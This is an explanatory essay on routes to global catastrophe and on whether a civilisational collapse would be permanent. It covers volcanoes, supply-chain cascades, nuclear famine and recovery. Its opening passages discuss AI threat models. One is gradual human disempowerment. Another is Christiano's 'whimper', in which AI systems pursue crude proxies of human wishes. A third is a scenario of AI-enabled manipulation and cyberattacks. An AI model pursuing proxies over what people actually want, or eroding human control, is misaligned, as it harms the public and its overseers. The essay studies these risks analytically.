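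If AI replaced most human labour and thought, institutions would no longer need people's work and would lose that reason to look after them. Workers could no longer gain much by striking, and soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part. Voting and consumer choice might survive but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which would make the public less likely to resist. Eventually people might be unable to regain control, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if everyone were alive and comfortable.

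Christiano's "whimper" is similar, but in his account AI systems pursue crude measures of what people want. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could hold even if the systems did as they were told, so solving the technical alignment problem would not be enough to prevent the outcome they describe.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people would fail to act while they still could. The owners of automated companies would be human at first, and other voters would greatly outnumber them. A government could tax the companies and share the money. Oil is a partial comparison, because it also lets a state raise money without relying much on its citizens' work. Several oil-rich states allow their citizens few political rights, but Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund and remains a democracy.

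Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. If the comparison is fair, the effect of AI will depend partly on how strong a country's institutions are when automation arrives, which supports the Cambridge emphasis on vulnerability. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike oil, can write newspapers and advise ministers, and because Norway still needs Norwegians to run nearly everything else. A country that kept people in charge might also fall behind rivals that did not, as the careful companies do in Critch and Russell's story. Nobody has observed a society in which most people's work was unnecessary, so the argument relies heavily on such comparisons.

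### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, combines all three routes in one scenario. She distinguishes two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a single superintelligent system whose influence reaches everywhere causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each damaging a part of society. The damage interacts and gradually weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

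She wants to bridge a division that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed in 2023. Hinton said his worries about AI differed from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Under the accumulative hypothesis, some of the harms that concern Gebru could become existentially serious.

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario takes place in 2040. "MISTER" comes from the initials of the harms that have built up by then.

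| Harm | Conditions in 2040 | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and fabricated evidence make rational public debate almost impossible | Tool for attackers |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids; small laboratories make pathogens | Tool for attackers |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor people much as authoritarian states do, and citizens censor themselves | Solvent of control |
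| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% hold over 70% of wealth, and trading systems amplify one another's swings | Solvent of control and shared point of failure |
| Rights infringement | Companies and governments profile people without having to justify it | Solvent of control |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. After years of fabricated news, many people distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make worse mistakes as conditions become more volatile. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

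Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but the trigger in the scenario is an attack that cuts off power on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario shows that earlier damage could make a huge attack worse. It would support the accumulative hypothesis better if the trigger were small.

One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Her example supports the claim that disruption spreads quickly, but not that it lasts, since most economies were growing again by 2021.

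The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it is more realistic than a scenario with a single machine pursuing a single goal. She wants researchers to run simulations and monitor how close societies are to critical thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say where the thresholds lie. The comparison with finance is also discouraging, because regulators had far better data on banks than anyone has on public trust, and most of them did not foresee the 2008 crisis.

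Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, together with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. She also thinks safety researchers should give the accumulation of social harms as much attention as the failure of superintelligent systems. Existing regulators could do some of the monitoring, which would be useful even if the harms never grew into a catastrophe. Equal attention is harder to justify without some estimate of how likely each route to catastrophe is, which Kasirzadeh leaves to later research.

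## Can ordinary shocks grow into a global catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh's scenario needed a huge attack to set off the collapse, but Liu and colleagues claimed that a series of events too small to attract much notice could be enough. Researchers can check part of this claim because moderate eruptions, stranded ships and faulty software updates happen often, and there are good records of how far the damage spread and what stopped it.

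### Small eruptions in busy places

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argued that a moderate eruption could now cause a global catastrophe, because shipping lanes, undersea cables and air routes are concentrated near active volcanoes. They focused on eruptions of 3 to 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, whereas earlier research on global volcanic risk had mostly dealt with eruptions of 7 and 8. Each step up the index usually means about ten times as much erupted material.

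Their main evidence is that a small eruption did nearly seven times as much economic damage as one a hundred times larger. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy about $5 billion, more than any other eruption on record. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, a 6, cost about $740 million in 2021 prices.

Pinatubo killed several hundred people, while the ash from Eyjafjallajökull killed practically nobody, and the $5 billion in losses was less than 0.01% of the world's output that year. The comparison is good evidence that location can matter more than size for economic losses, but it doesn't show the same for deaths. Aviation authorities also learned from the experience. Before 2010 the rule was to avoid ash altogether, but during the closure regulators set limits on how much ash an aircraft could safely fly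 through. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted more powerfully in 2011, airlines cancelled about 900 flights, compared with around 100,000 the year before.

Mani and colleagues identified seven "pinch points" where important networks lie near volcanoes: northern Taiwan, the border between China and North Korea, the Luzon Strait, the Strait of Malacca, the Mediterranean, the North Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Ash near Taipei, for example, could interrupt power and shipping for TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips. In 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan caused similar disruption in the Luzon Strait, setting off underwater landslides that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables.

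The largest losses they cite come from an economic model of bigger eruptions, at 6 on the index. If Merapi in Indonesia closed the airspace of three countries, the world might lose up to $2.51 trillion of output over five years. If Mount Rainier closed airspace across the northern United States and parts of Canada, the loss might reach $7.63 trillion. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the Rainier figure is about 1.5% of five years' output. A loss of that size would push many people into poverty, and some would die as a result, but far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

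The article is a short commentary with a diagram of possible chains of failure, but it gives no probabilities for them. When CSER announced it, Mani said that moderate eruptions were a more probable route to catastrophe than colossal ones. Moderate eruptions are certainly more frequent, but nobody has estimated the chance that the disruption they cause would grow into a catastrophe, so the two routes cannot be compared. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would fare in global disasters, finds that the direct effects of eruptions, such as ash and mudflows, matter globally mostly at magnitude 7 or 8. Both positions could be right, because Mani and colleagues are writing mainly about indirect effects.

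### Four cascades and how they ended

In March 2021 a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. Mani and colleagues cite an estimate that the closure cost world trade $6–10 billion a week. A longer disruption began in late 2023, when Houthi forces in Yemen started attacking ships in the Red Sea. In early 2024 trade through the canal fell to roughly half its usual volume. Shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa instead, and the cargo still arrived, though voyages took longer and freight rates rose sharply.

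The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 showed how much the state of an organisation affects the harm it suffers from a shock. Most American airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta took about five days and cancelled about 7,000 flights because it struggled to restart the system that assigns crews to planes. Liu and colleagues would expect this pattern, seen here on the scale of a single company.

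On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, as power stations disconnected one after another. The lines to France also disconnected automatically, which stopped the blackout from spreading to the rest of Europe. Engineers then reconnected the lines and used power from France and Morocco to help restart the Spanish grid, and almost everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

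Covid-19 was by far the worst of the four. It began with a handful of infections, reached nearly every country and killed up to 20 million people, about 0.25% of humanity. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, and the United Nations estimated that over 100 million more people went hungry. Yet farms, power stations and waterworks kept running almost everywhere, and output grew by about 6% the following year.

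Those services kept running because their staff kept coming to work, and the virus killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. A disease that killed one in three might keep lorry drivers and power engineers at home, and a long failure of water or electricity could then kill more people than the infection. But people might also take precautions against such a disease much sooner, and so infect fewer others. Covid-19 does not show which effect would be stronger.

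### When governments stop selling food

Export bans show how government responses can make a shock grow. In late 2007 India restricted rice exports to protect its consumers, and Vietnam and others followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy before prices rose further. The price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months, to around $1,000 a tonne, although the world rice harvest had not failed. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that such trade policies accounted for about 45% of the increase in the rice price between 2006 and 2008.

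The crisis ended almost as quickly as it had begun. In May 2008 Japan signalled that it might release imported rice from its stocks. This credible promise of supplies helped to calm the fear that had driven prices up, and they began to fall before any of the rice had been shipped. There were riots in several countries, and Haiti's parliament dismissed the prime minister, but there was no mass famine.

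Something similar happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. World food prices reached a record in March, and many governments restricted exports. In July the two sides agreed to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports, and by December the United Nations food price index was slightly below its level a year earlier.

The Bengal famine of 1943 is a reason not to take too much comfort from these episodes. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off a source of imported rice, and other Indian provinces had restricted grain sales to their neighbours. Perhaps 3 million of Bengal's 60 million people died, about 5%. Historians still disagree about how short the harvest was and how much wartime inflation and British policy were to blame. But few doubt that the restrictions made the famine worse, and a province might have expected more help from others in the same empire than one sovereign state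 can expect from another.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Research on the famine that might follow a nuclear war gives the most detailed estimate of how much the response to a disaster can enlarge it, although a nuclear war is not an ordinary shock. In a 2022 study, Lili Xia and colleagues linked a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. They tested six amounts of soot that burning cities might send into the upper atmosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and calculated how many people each country could feed from its own production in the second year after the war. They assumed that international food trade had stopped and that people had already eaten the stored food. They also assumed that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would give as many people as possible a minimum ration and the rest nothing.

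| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Share of world population without food | Could the world feed everyone if it shared food equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% | Yes, with no change in diets or waste |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% | Yes, if households halved their food waste |
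| 27 | 250, more powerful | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% | Enough to survive, if households wasted nothing |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% | Only if people also ate all the grain now fed to livestock |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% | No |

In every scenario, hunger threatens nine to eighteen times as many people as the explosions kill. The smallest war would cut the calories from the main crops by about 7%, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961, but in the model all the hunger it causes comes from countries failing to share food. The same is true of wars that produce up to 47 million tonnes of soot, though on increasingly optimistic assumptions about sharing. Only in the largest war would the world be unable to grow enough food.

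Later research has questioned this calculation from both directions. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel, contrasts it with a 2024 study in which Rivers and colleagues modelled continued trade together with fast, large-scale adaptation. They concluded that many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths were preventable. But Jehn's own research on trade found severe disruption even after a smaller nuclear war. He thinks there is a high chance that one export ban would provoke another until global trade shut down, as began to happen on a much smaller scale in 2007–08, and he knows of no worked-out plan for preventing it. Xia and colleagues also left out shortages of fertiliser and pesticides, which could reduce harvests further, and foods that can be grown with little sunlight, which could add to supplies.

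The amount of soot is even more uncertain. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that far less would reach the upper atmosphere. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species*, reports their result beside that of Xia and colleagues without choosing between them. Jehn objects that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. But he also notes that most of the studies predicting a severe winter use the same underlying climate data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Published views on whether modern cities would burn fiercely enough to cause such a winter range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

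Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly do not. He suspects that institutional interests help explain the split, since a war that starved the attacker would undermine the case for being able to strike first. This possible bias is a reason to want independent replication, but it does not show which side is right about the physics.

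The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, leaves the question open. Its committee did no modelling of its own and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, whereas about half is more likely. The committee also expected global connections both to spread the harm and to give other countries a way to help.

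The gap between the last two columns of the table is the most useful result for the dispute over ordinary shocks. A war that produced 16 million tonnes of soot would be a terrible regional disaster if trade and sharing held up, but it would probably pass the threshold for a global catastrophe if they failed. This strongly supports the Cambridge researchers' claim that the response can decide the outcome. But the scenario still starts with 250 nuclear explosions, which any hazard-based list would include.

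### Modelling the risks as a network

Other researchers have tried to measure how dangers set one another off. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) presents a model based on the World Economic Forum's 2013 annual survey, in which more than 1,000 experts assessed 50 global risks. The experts rated how likely each risk was to occur in the next decade, from 1 to 5, and each chose up to ten pairs of risks they thought influenced each other most. Together they chose 515 of the 1,225 possible pairs (42%).

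In the model, each risk is either active or inactive in any month. An inactive risk can start by itself or because a connected risk is active, and an active one can end. The researchers compare this to houses in a city, some of which catch fire on their own and some from their neighbours. The probability that an inactive risk becomes active in a given month is

P = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

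where p is the chance that it starts by itself, q is the chance that it catches from any one active neighbour, and n is the number of active neighbours. With invented values of 1% for p and 0.5% for q, a risk with no active neighbours has a 1% chance of starting in a month, and a risk with ten has a 5.8% chance.

Szymanski and colleagues then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to find which of the 50 risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012, and fitted the model to that record. The version with connections between risks fitted significantly better than one in which every risk was independent. Severe income inequality was the risk most likely to start and the one expected to set off the most others. Cyberattacks started often but set off few other risks.

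*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to the surveys up to 2017. It also repeats a result from the original model that if risks cannot start by themselves, the chance that a cascade from a single risk is still going falls exponentially with time. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because the chance must eventually fall that way in any model of this kind with a fixed number of risks that can all switch off. The speed of the decline is the informative part, and it comes from fitting the model to thirteen years without a global catastrophe.

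Relying on expert opinion causes further problems. The experts chose the connections between risks after living through the 2008 financial crisis, and the researchers tested those connections against a period that included it, so a good fit partly reflects hindsight. The experts' likelihood scores also largely determine the results, because the model uses the same score to derive each risk's chances of starting on its own, being triggered by another risk, and continuing. Four of the five most contagious risks are also the four that the experts rated most likely. Niu and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people judge relative probabilities better than absolute ones, and that fitting the model to history corrects the absolute level. That is reasonable, but fitting the model to history cannot correct a mistaken belief about which risks are connected if the events that would expose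 the mistake have not happened.

The list of risks also changes from year to year. Income inequality, the most contagious risk of 2013, was not listed as a risk from 2015 to 2017. *What could go wrong?*, a guide to published lists of catastrophes, notes that the 900 experts in the Forum's 2025 survey again saw inequality as influencing many other dangers. That influence may be a real finding or a widely shared opinion.

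Above all, the model does not measure severity. A food crisis that killed ten thousand people and one that killed a billion would each count as one active risk. Such models can help show which problems tend to occur together, but they cannot estimate the chance that a cascade kills a tenth of humanity.

### Collapses in the historical record

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys the fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that states built on domination tend to become more unequal over time, and that inequality makes them brittle, so a drought, invasion or epidemic they would once have survived can bring them down. Liu and colleagues similarly claim that weaknesses matter more than triggers. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because historians who know that a state fell will look for earlier signs of decay, and some very unequal states have lasted for centuries.

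Kemp also argues that collapse was often less terrible for ordinary people than for their rulers. Skeletal evidence suggests that people in parts of western Europe grew taller after Roman rule ended. This may be partly because the population had shrunk, leaving more land for each survivor. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because few people could go back to producing their own food and because states now have nuclear weapons. The historical record is therefore better evidence that states are fragile than that their fall kills most of their people. The prediction of mass death today depends on how the modern world differs from the past.

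A few small societies died out after losing contact with others. Szymanski and colleagues mention Pitcairn and Henderson, two remote Pacific islands whose people traded with the larger island of Mangareva. After an environmental disaster on Mangareva, the populations of Pitcairn and Henderson vanished. The islands were tiny, and archaeologists have to infer the cause from what the inhabitants left behind, but the case shows how a disaster in one place can destroy a community elsewhere.

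The only shocks that started small and killed about a tenth of humanity were diseases. The Black Death spread along trade routes in the fourteenth century. After 1492, infections from Europe and Africa, together with war and enslavement, killed perhaps 50 million or more people in the Americas, roughly a tenth of the world's population then, though estimates vary widely. Ordinary shocks can therefore become global catastrophes if they copy themselves. This supports the Cambridge approach less than it might, since every list of hazards already includes new diseases.

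### The case that cascades fade

None of the recent cascades came close to the threshold of killing 10% of humanity. Even for Covid-19, the death toll would have had to be 40 times the highest count. The others did mostly financial damage, and all of them ended within weeks or months except the Red Sea disruption, to which shipping companies adapted.

This pattern makes sense, because a failure that hurts many people gives many people a reason to stop it. Airlines pressed regulators to reopen airspace in 2010, and importers appealed to Japan for rice in 2008. Thousands of companies and officials each looked for a way around their own problem, so nobody needed a plan for the whole global system.

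Connections between places also allow help to arrive. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that once railways reached a district in colonial India, poor rains there caused far fewer deaths, because traders could bring in grain from elsewhere. Air travel spread Covid-19, but it also carried the vaccines, which companies developed in less than a year with research from several continents. A world with fewer connections might have had fewer infections at first but would also have waited longer for a vaccine.

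Even researchers looking for ordinary hazards that could escalate find relatively few. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster-reduction office in which experts assessed 302 hazards from a standard list and selected ten that could grow into a global catastrophe. The ten included nuclear weapons, deadly pandemics and volcanic haze, which have long been on the Oxford lists, but also infrastructure disruption and harmful algal blooms. The selection reflects expert judgement rather than measurement, but it conflicts with the idea that almost any hazard could cause a global catastrophe.

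### Why small shocks may be a poor guide

Supporters of the Cambridge view can reply that connections between systems damp small shocks but spread large ones. If so, a long series of small shocks that faded is poor evidence about what a large one would do.

An ordinary shock could grow into a catastrophe if each failure causes enough further failures. If each causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the average is 0.9, the total is ten, and if it is 0.99, the total is a hundred. If it is above one, the chain can keep growing until there is little left to fail. The average stays low when there are spare stocks, idle capacity and staff with time to help. A shock that uses these up raises the average for later failures, so a society could absorb many small shocks and then be overwhelmed by one only a few times larger.

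In 2015 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved that the effect of a dense network of loans between banks depends on the size of the losses. The network spreads small losses so thinly that other banks survive. Above a certain size, losses bring down more banks in a dense network than in a sparse one.

The result does not carry over neatly to food, because people who are slightly short of food can eat a little less, whereas a bank that falls slightly short of money may go bankrupt. Suppose ten countries each hold a reserve of 10 million tonnes of grain, and one of them loses 50 million tonnes of its harvest. Alone, it would be 40 million tonnes short. If all ten shared the loss equally, each would use up half its reserve and nobody would go hungry. Now suppose the loss is 120 million tonnes. Alone, the country would be 110 million tonnes short. If all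 ten shared the loss, each would be 2 million tonnes short, or 20 million in total. More countries would be in trouble, but there would be much less hunger.

The greater danger with food is that trade stops after countries have come to depend on it. Xia and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if food trade had stopped in 2010 without any war or bad harvest. Domestic production would have left about 5% of the world's people, some 350 million, without food. That is below the threshold for a global catastrophe, and it assumes that nobody responded by planting more or eating less meat. But it is a very large loss from political decisions alone, and it would add to the harm from whatever had frightened governments into stopping trade.

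The reply therefore works best for banks, electricity grids and other systems whose parts either function or fail. For food, whether it works depends on how governments would behave under more pressure than any has faced since the Second World War.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

The number of middle-sized disasters would be useful evidence. Niu and colleagues cite research on blackouts in several countries which found that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. Suppose, as an invented example, that cascades killing at least a million people happen once in 20 years. If a tenfold increase in deaths makes a cascade ten times rarer, one that kills at least 800 million would happen about once in 16,000 years. If it makes a cascade only about three times rarer, such an event would happen about once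 in 570 years, or a roughly 16% chance per century.

Cascades that kill 10 million people or more would happen once every 200 years in the first world and about once every 63 years in the second. Researchers could in principle count such events, although they would have to agree on which famines and epidemics were cascades. A low count would not rule out the kind of fragility the tied ladders have, because a system that either holds or fails completely would have hardly any middle-sized disasters.

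Comparing indirect with direct losses would also help. If cascades tend to fade, indirect losses should stay roughly proportional to direct losses as shocks grow, but if large shocks exhaust the buffers, indirect losses should grow faster. Insurers and economists already collect much of the necessary data for storms, earthquakes and power cuts, though mostly for shocks within one country.

Researchers can test this most directly by studying food exports, and they can start before any catastrophe occurs. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–08, 2010–11, 2020, 2022 and 2023, after shocks of different kinds and sizes. If restrictions grew only in proportion to the shortfall, trade would probably absorb a bad year, but if they grew much faster, that would suggest a very bad year could close the market. The most severe test would be a year when harvests failed in several big exporting countries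 at once. Any such comparison would have to account for the rice crisis, when governments restricted exports even though there was no shortfall.

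## Would a global collapse be permanent?

If a shock grew until food supplies, electricity and government failed worldwide, Oxford and Cambridge researchers could agree about how it happened and still disagree about how much it should count. Ord wants people to work much harder on problems that could cause extinction or what AlterNet calls an "unrecoverable collapse". Even a collapse that killed billions would not meet that standard if survivors would rebuild, so the hazards that could kill everyone would remain his top priorities. The Cambridge researchers mostly set their threshold at a global catastrophe, which a collapse would meet whether or not survivors later rebuilt.

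### How the threshold changes the ranking

Suppose, as an invented example, that this century a cascade has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a global collapse that kills half of humanity, and an engineered virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Among people alive now, the expected deaths are 80 million from the collapse and 8 million from the virus, so the collapse ranks first. If only existential catastrophes count, the ranking depends on the chance that survivors of the collapse rebuild.

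| Chance that survivors rebuild | Chance of a permanent collapse this century | Compared with the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1 in 500,000 | 500 times less likely |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | Equally likely |
| 90% | 1 in 500 | Twice as likely |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | Ten times as likely |

The best-known estimates of the chance of recovery run from about 90% to 99.99%. In this example, collapse is too large a risk to ignore at the low end of that range but small enough to ignore at the high end. People who are optimistic about recovery can therefore ignore collapse only if they are very optimistic or think it is much less likely than 1 in 50.

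### How many people would have to survive

A collapse would be permanent if the survivors died out, or if they lived on but never regained modern technology. Luisa Rodriguez studied the first possibility in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*

One estimate of the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Smaller groups would not necessarily die out. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

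| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, after a war that also used biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

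She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

She starts with the one to two billion people who live by subsistence farming and already know how to feed themselves without industry. Other survivors would have a "grace period", living on leftover food while they learned to farm or fish. By her rough calculation, the leftovers would last billions of people only a few months to a year, and she expects many to die fighting over them. A much smaller population could live on the leftovers for years.

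The strongest evidence against Rodriguez comes from explorers. More than 100 fit, well-supplied men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques that the local Inuit had practised for generations. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have knives, lighters, plastic sheeting and survival manuals, and that many would be in places they already knew. Manuals are a weaker substitute for experience than she suggests, but the objection hardly applies to the farmers.

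Some regions would also be much safer than others. In the models she cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C and the Southern by 5–10°C. Farming might therefore continue in New Zealand, Australia and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. New Zealand's dependence on imported fuel would make life there harder, but probably not impossible.

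Rodriguez uses a calculation to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000.

The result depends more on the groups' fates being independent than on each group's 99% chance of dying out. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that something, such as cold that lasts much longer than expected, kills every group, and that the groups' fates are otherwise independent. Each group's overall chance of dying out can still be 99%, but the chance of extinction rises to about 1 in 20. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low. A southern refuge could increase the correlation, because survivors crowded into one part of Australia would face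 the same droughts, epidemics and wars.

She also calls her work a first step and says she spent five to ten hours on food and water after the mildest disaster, and only one or two on violent conflict. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a reviewer at Cambridge, reached much the same conclusion in *Extinction of the human species*. He finds that most of the dangers he considers could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to kill everyone by themselves, and he calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several of them in combination. The two schools are therefore much closer on whether people would survive a collapse than on whether a collapse should rank below extinction.

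Past losses offer limited support for the same conclusion. Ord notes that the Black Death killed a quarter to a half of the people in the regions it reached without causing a collapse across Europe. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse, adds that Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and no known disaster has killed more than about a fifth of humanity. The worst regional case is less reassuring. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Most of the indigenous states no longer exist, although descendants of their people still live there.

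### Could the survivors rebuild industry?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill considered a disaster that killed 99% of people and left 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. He thought the survivors would probably re-industrialise because they would inherit machines, buildings and written knowledge that nobody had in 2500 BC. He put the chance at roughly 95%, or 90% if people had already used up the easily accessible coal.

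Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99% in a draft from 2019–20, which she posted more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She imagined survivors whose descendants returned to hunting and gathering. They would need another agricultural revolution, which seems likely because farming began independently in several places once the climate became stable after the last ice age. They would also need another industrial revolution, and there has been only one. She suggests this may be because industry spread from Britain too quickly for anyone else to invent it separately. Historians disagree about whether imperial Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing.

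Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She then considered the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out first. The record of the human genus suggests that this chance is below 1 in 870,000 per year, which adds up to at most about 0.01% over 100 years and 4% over 33,000. She based her odds of recovery roughly on those two percentages.

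The calculation therefore measures whether people would stay alive long enough to recover, and assumes that those who did would recover. It is more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate. It also depends on how often farming societies industrialise. Elsewhere in the draft, Rodriguez allows that, on a pessimistic reading of history, industry might take 90,000 years on average to appear, which would leave about a 9% chance that a natural disaster came first.

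Surviving knowledge could make recovery much faster. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Books matter because people cannot always recover a skill from examples alone. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, although their ancestors had arrived by sea. Her evidence that people can relearn such skills includes an American machinist who built a metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. But he already knew what a lathe was for and did not have to grow his own food.

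### What might stop them

A shortage of fuel is the most familiar obstacle to recovery, and one of the latent risks that a collapse would activate. Rodriguez points out that a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. But the mine uses enormous machines, so its output doesn't show how much coal survivors could dig with hand tools. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her research and wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, has called an industrial revolution without coal "at a minimum, very difficult".

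Charcoal is the most likely substitute, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with it. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing Britain's coal with wood in 1850 would have taken a forest about one and a half times the size of England and Wales. That was impossible for Britain, but the same area is less than 1% of the world's present forest, and a world of 80 million people would have plenty of spare land. It might be harder to find enough workers to cut and carry the wood, because the same small population would also have to grow its food. Easily mined sulphur would be scarce too, though survivors could make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral.

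Rodriguez later became more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. If warming were extreme, temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers. MacAskill is more optimistic about warming before a collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that it is hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to collapse, since richer countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer less. After a collapse there would be no rich countries to adapt, though people could still move towards the poles.

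Leftover weapons would be dangerous mainly after a partial collapse. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to launch a nuclear missile or spread a pathogen across continents, but a government that kept some of its bases running could do so.

A pathogen that persisted in the environment would be worse, because scattered groups could all meet the same fate. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the concern about "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, arguing that they would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. An organism that infected crops as well as people could reach survivors in most refuges.

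Survivors might also suffer a second disaster before recovering from the first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's example is a world so damaged by nuclear war that it could not divert an asteroid. That combination is very unlikely, since the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide striking in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Even over 33,000 years of recovery, the chance would be only about 0.3%. Repeated collapses seem a more serious problem. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel and ore to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less sure there is enough to rebuild many times. If each collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, the chance of recovering from seven in a row would be a little under half, and the odds would probably get worse as fuel ran down.

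### Is recovery enough?

Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, wrote a chapter on recovery for the 2023 book *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment under A Happier World's post, he said its main conclusion was that extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. If they never improved, the result would be what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, so the Oxford researchers have a reason, on their own terms, to worry about temporary collapses. But a recovered world might also be better than this one, and there is very little evidence either way.

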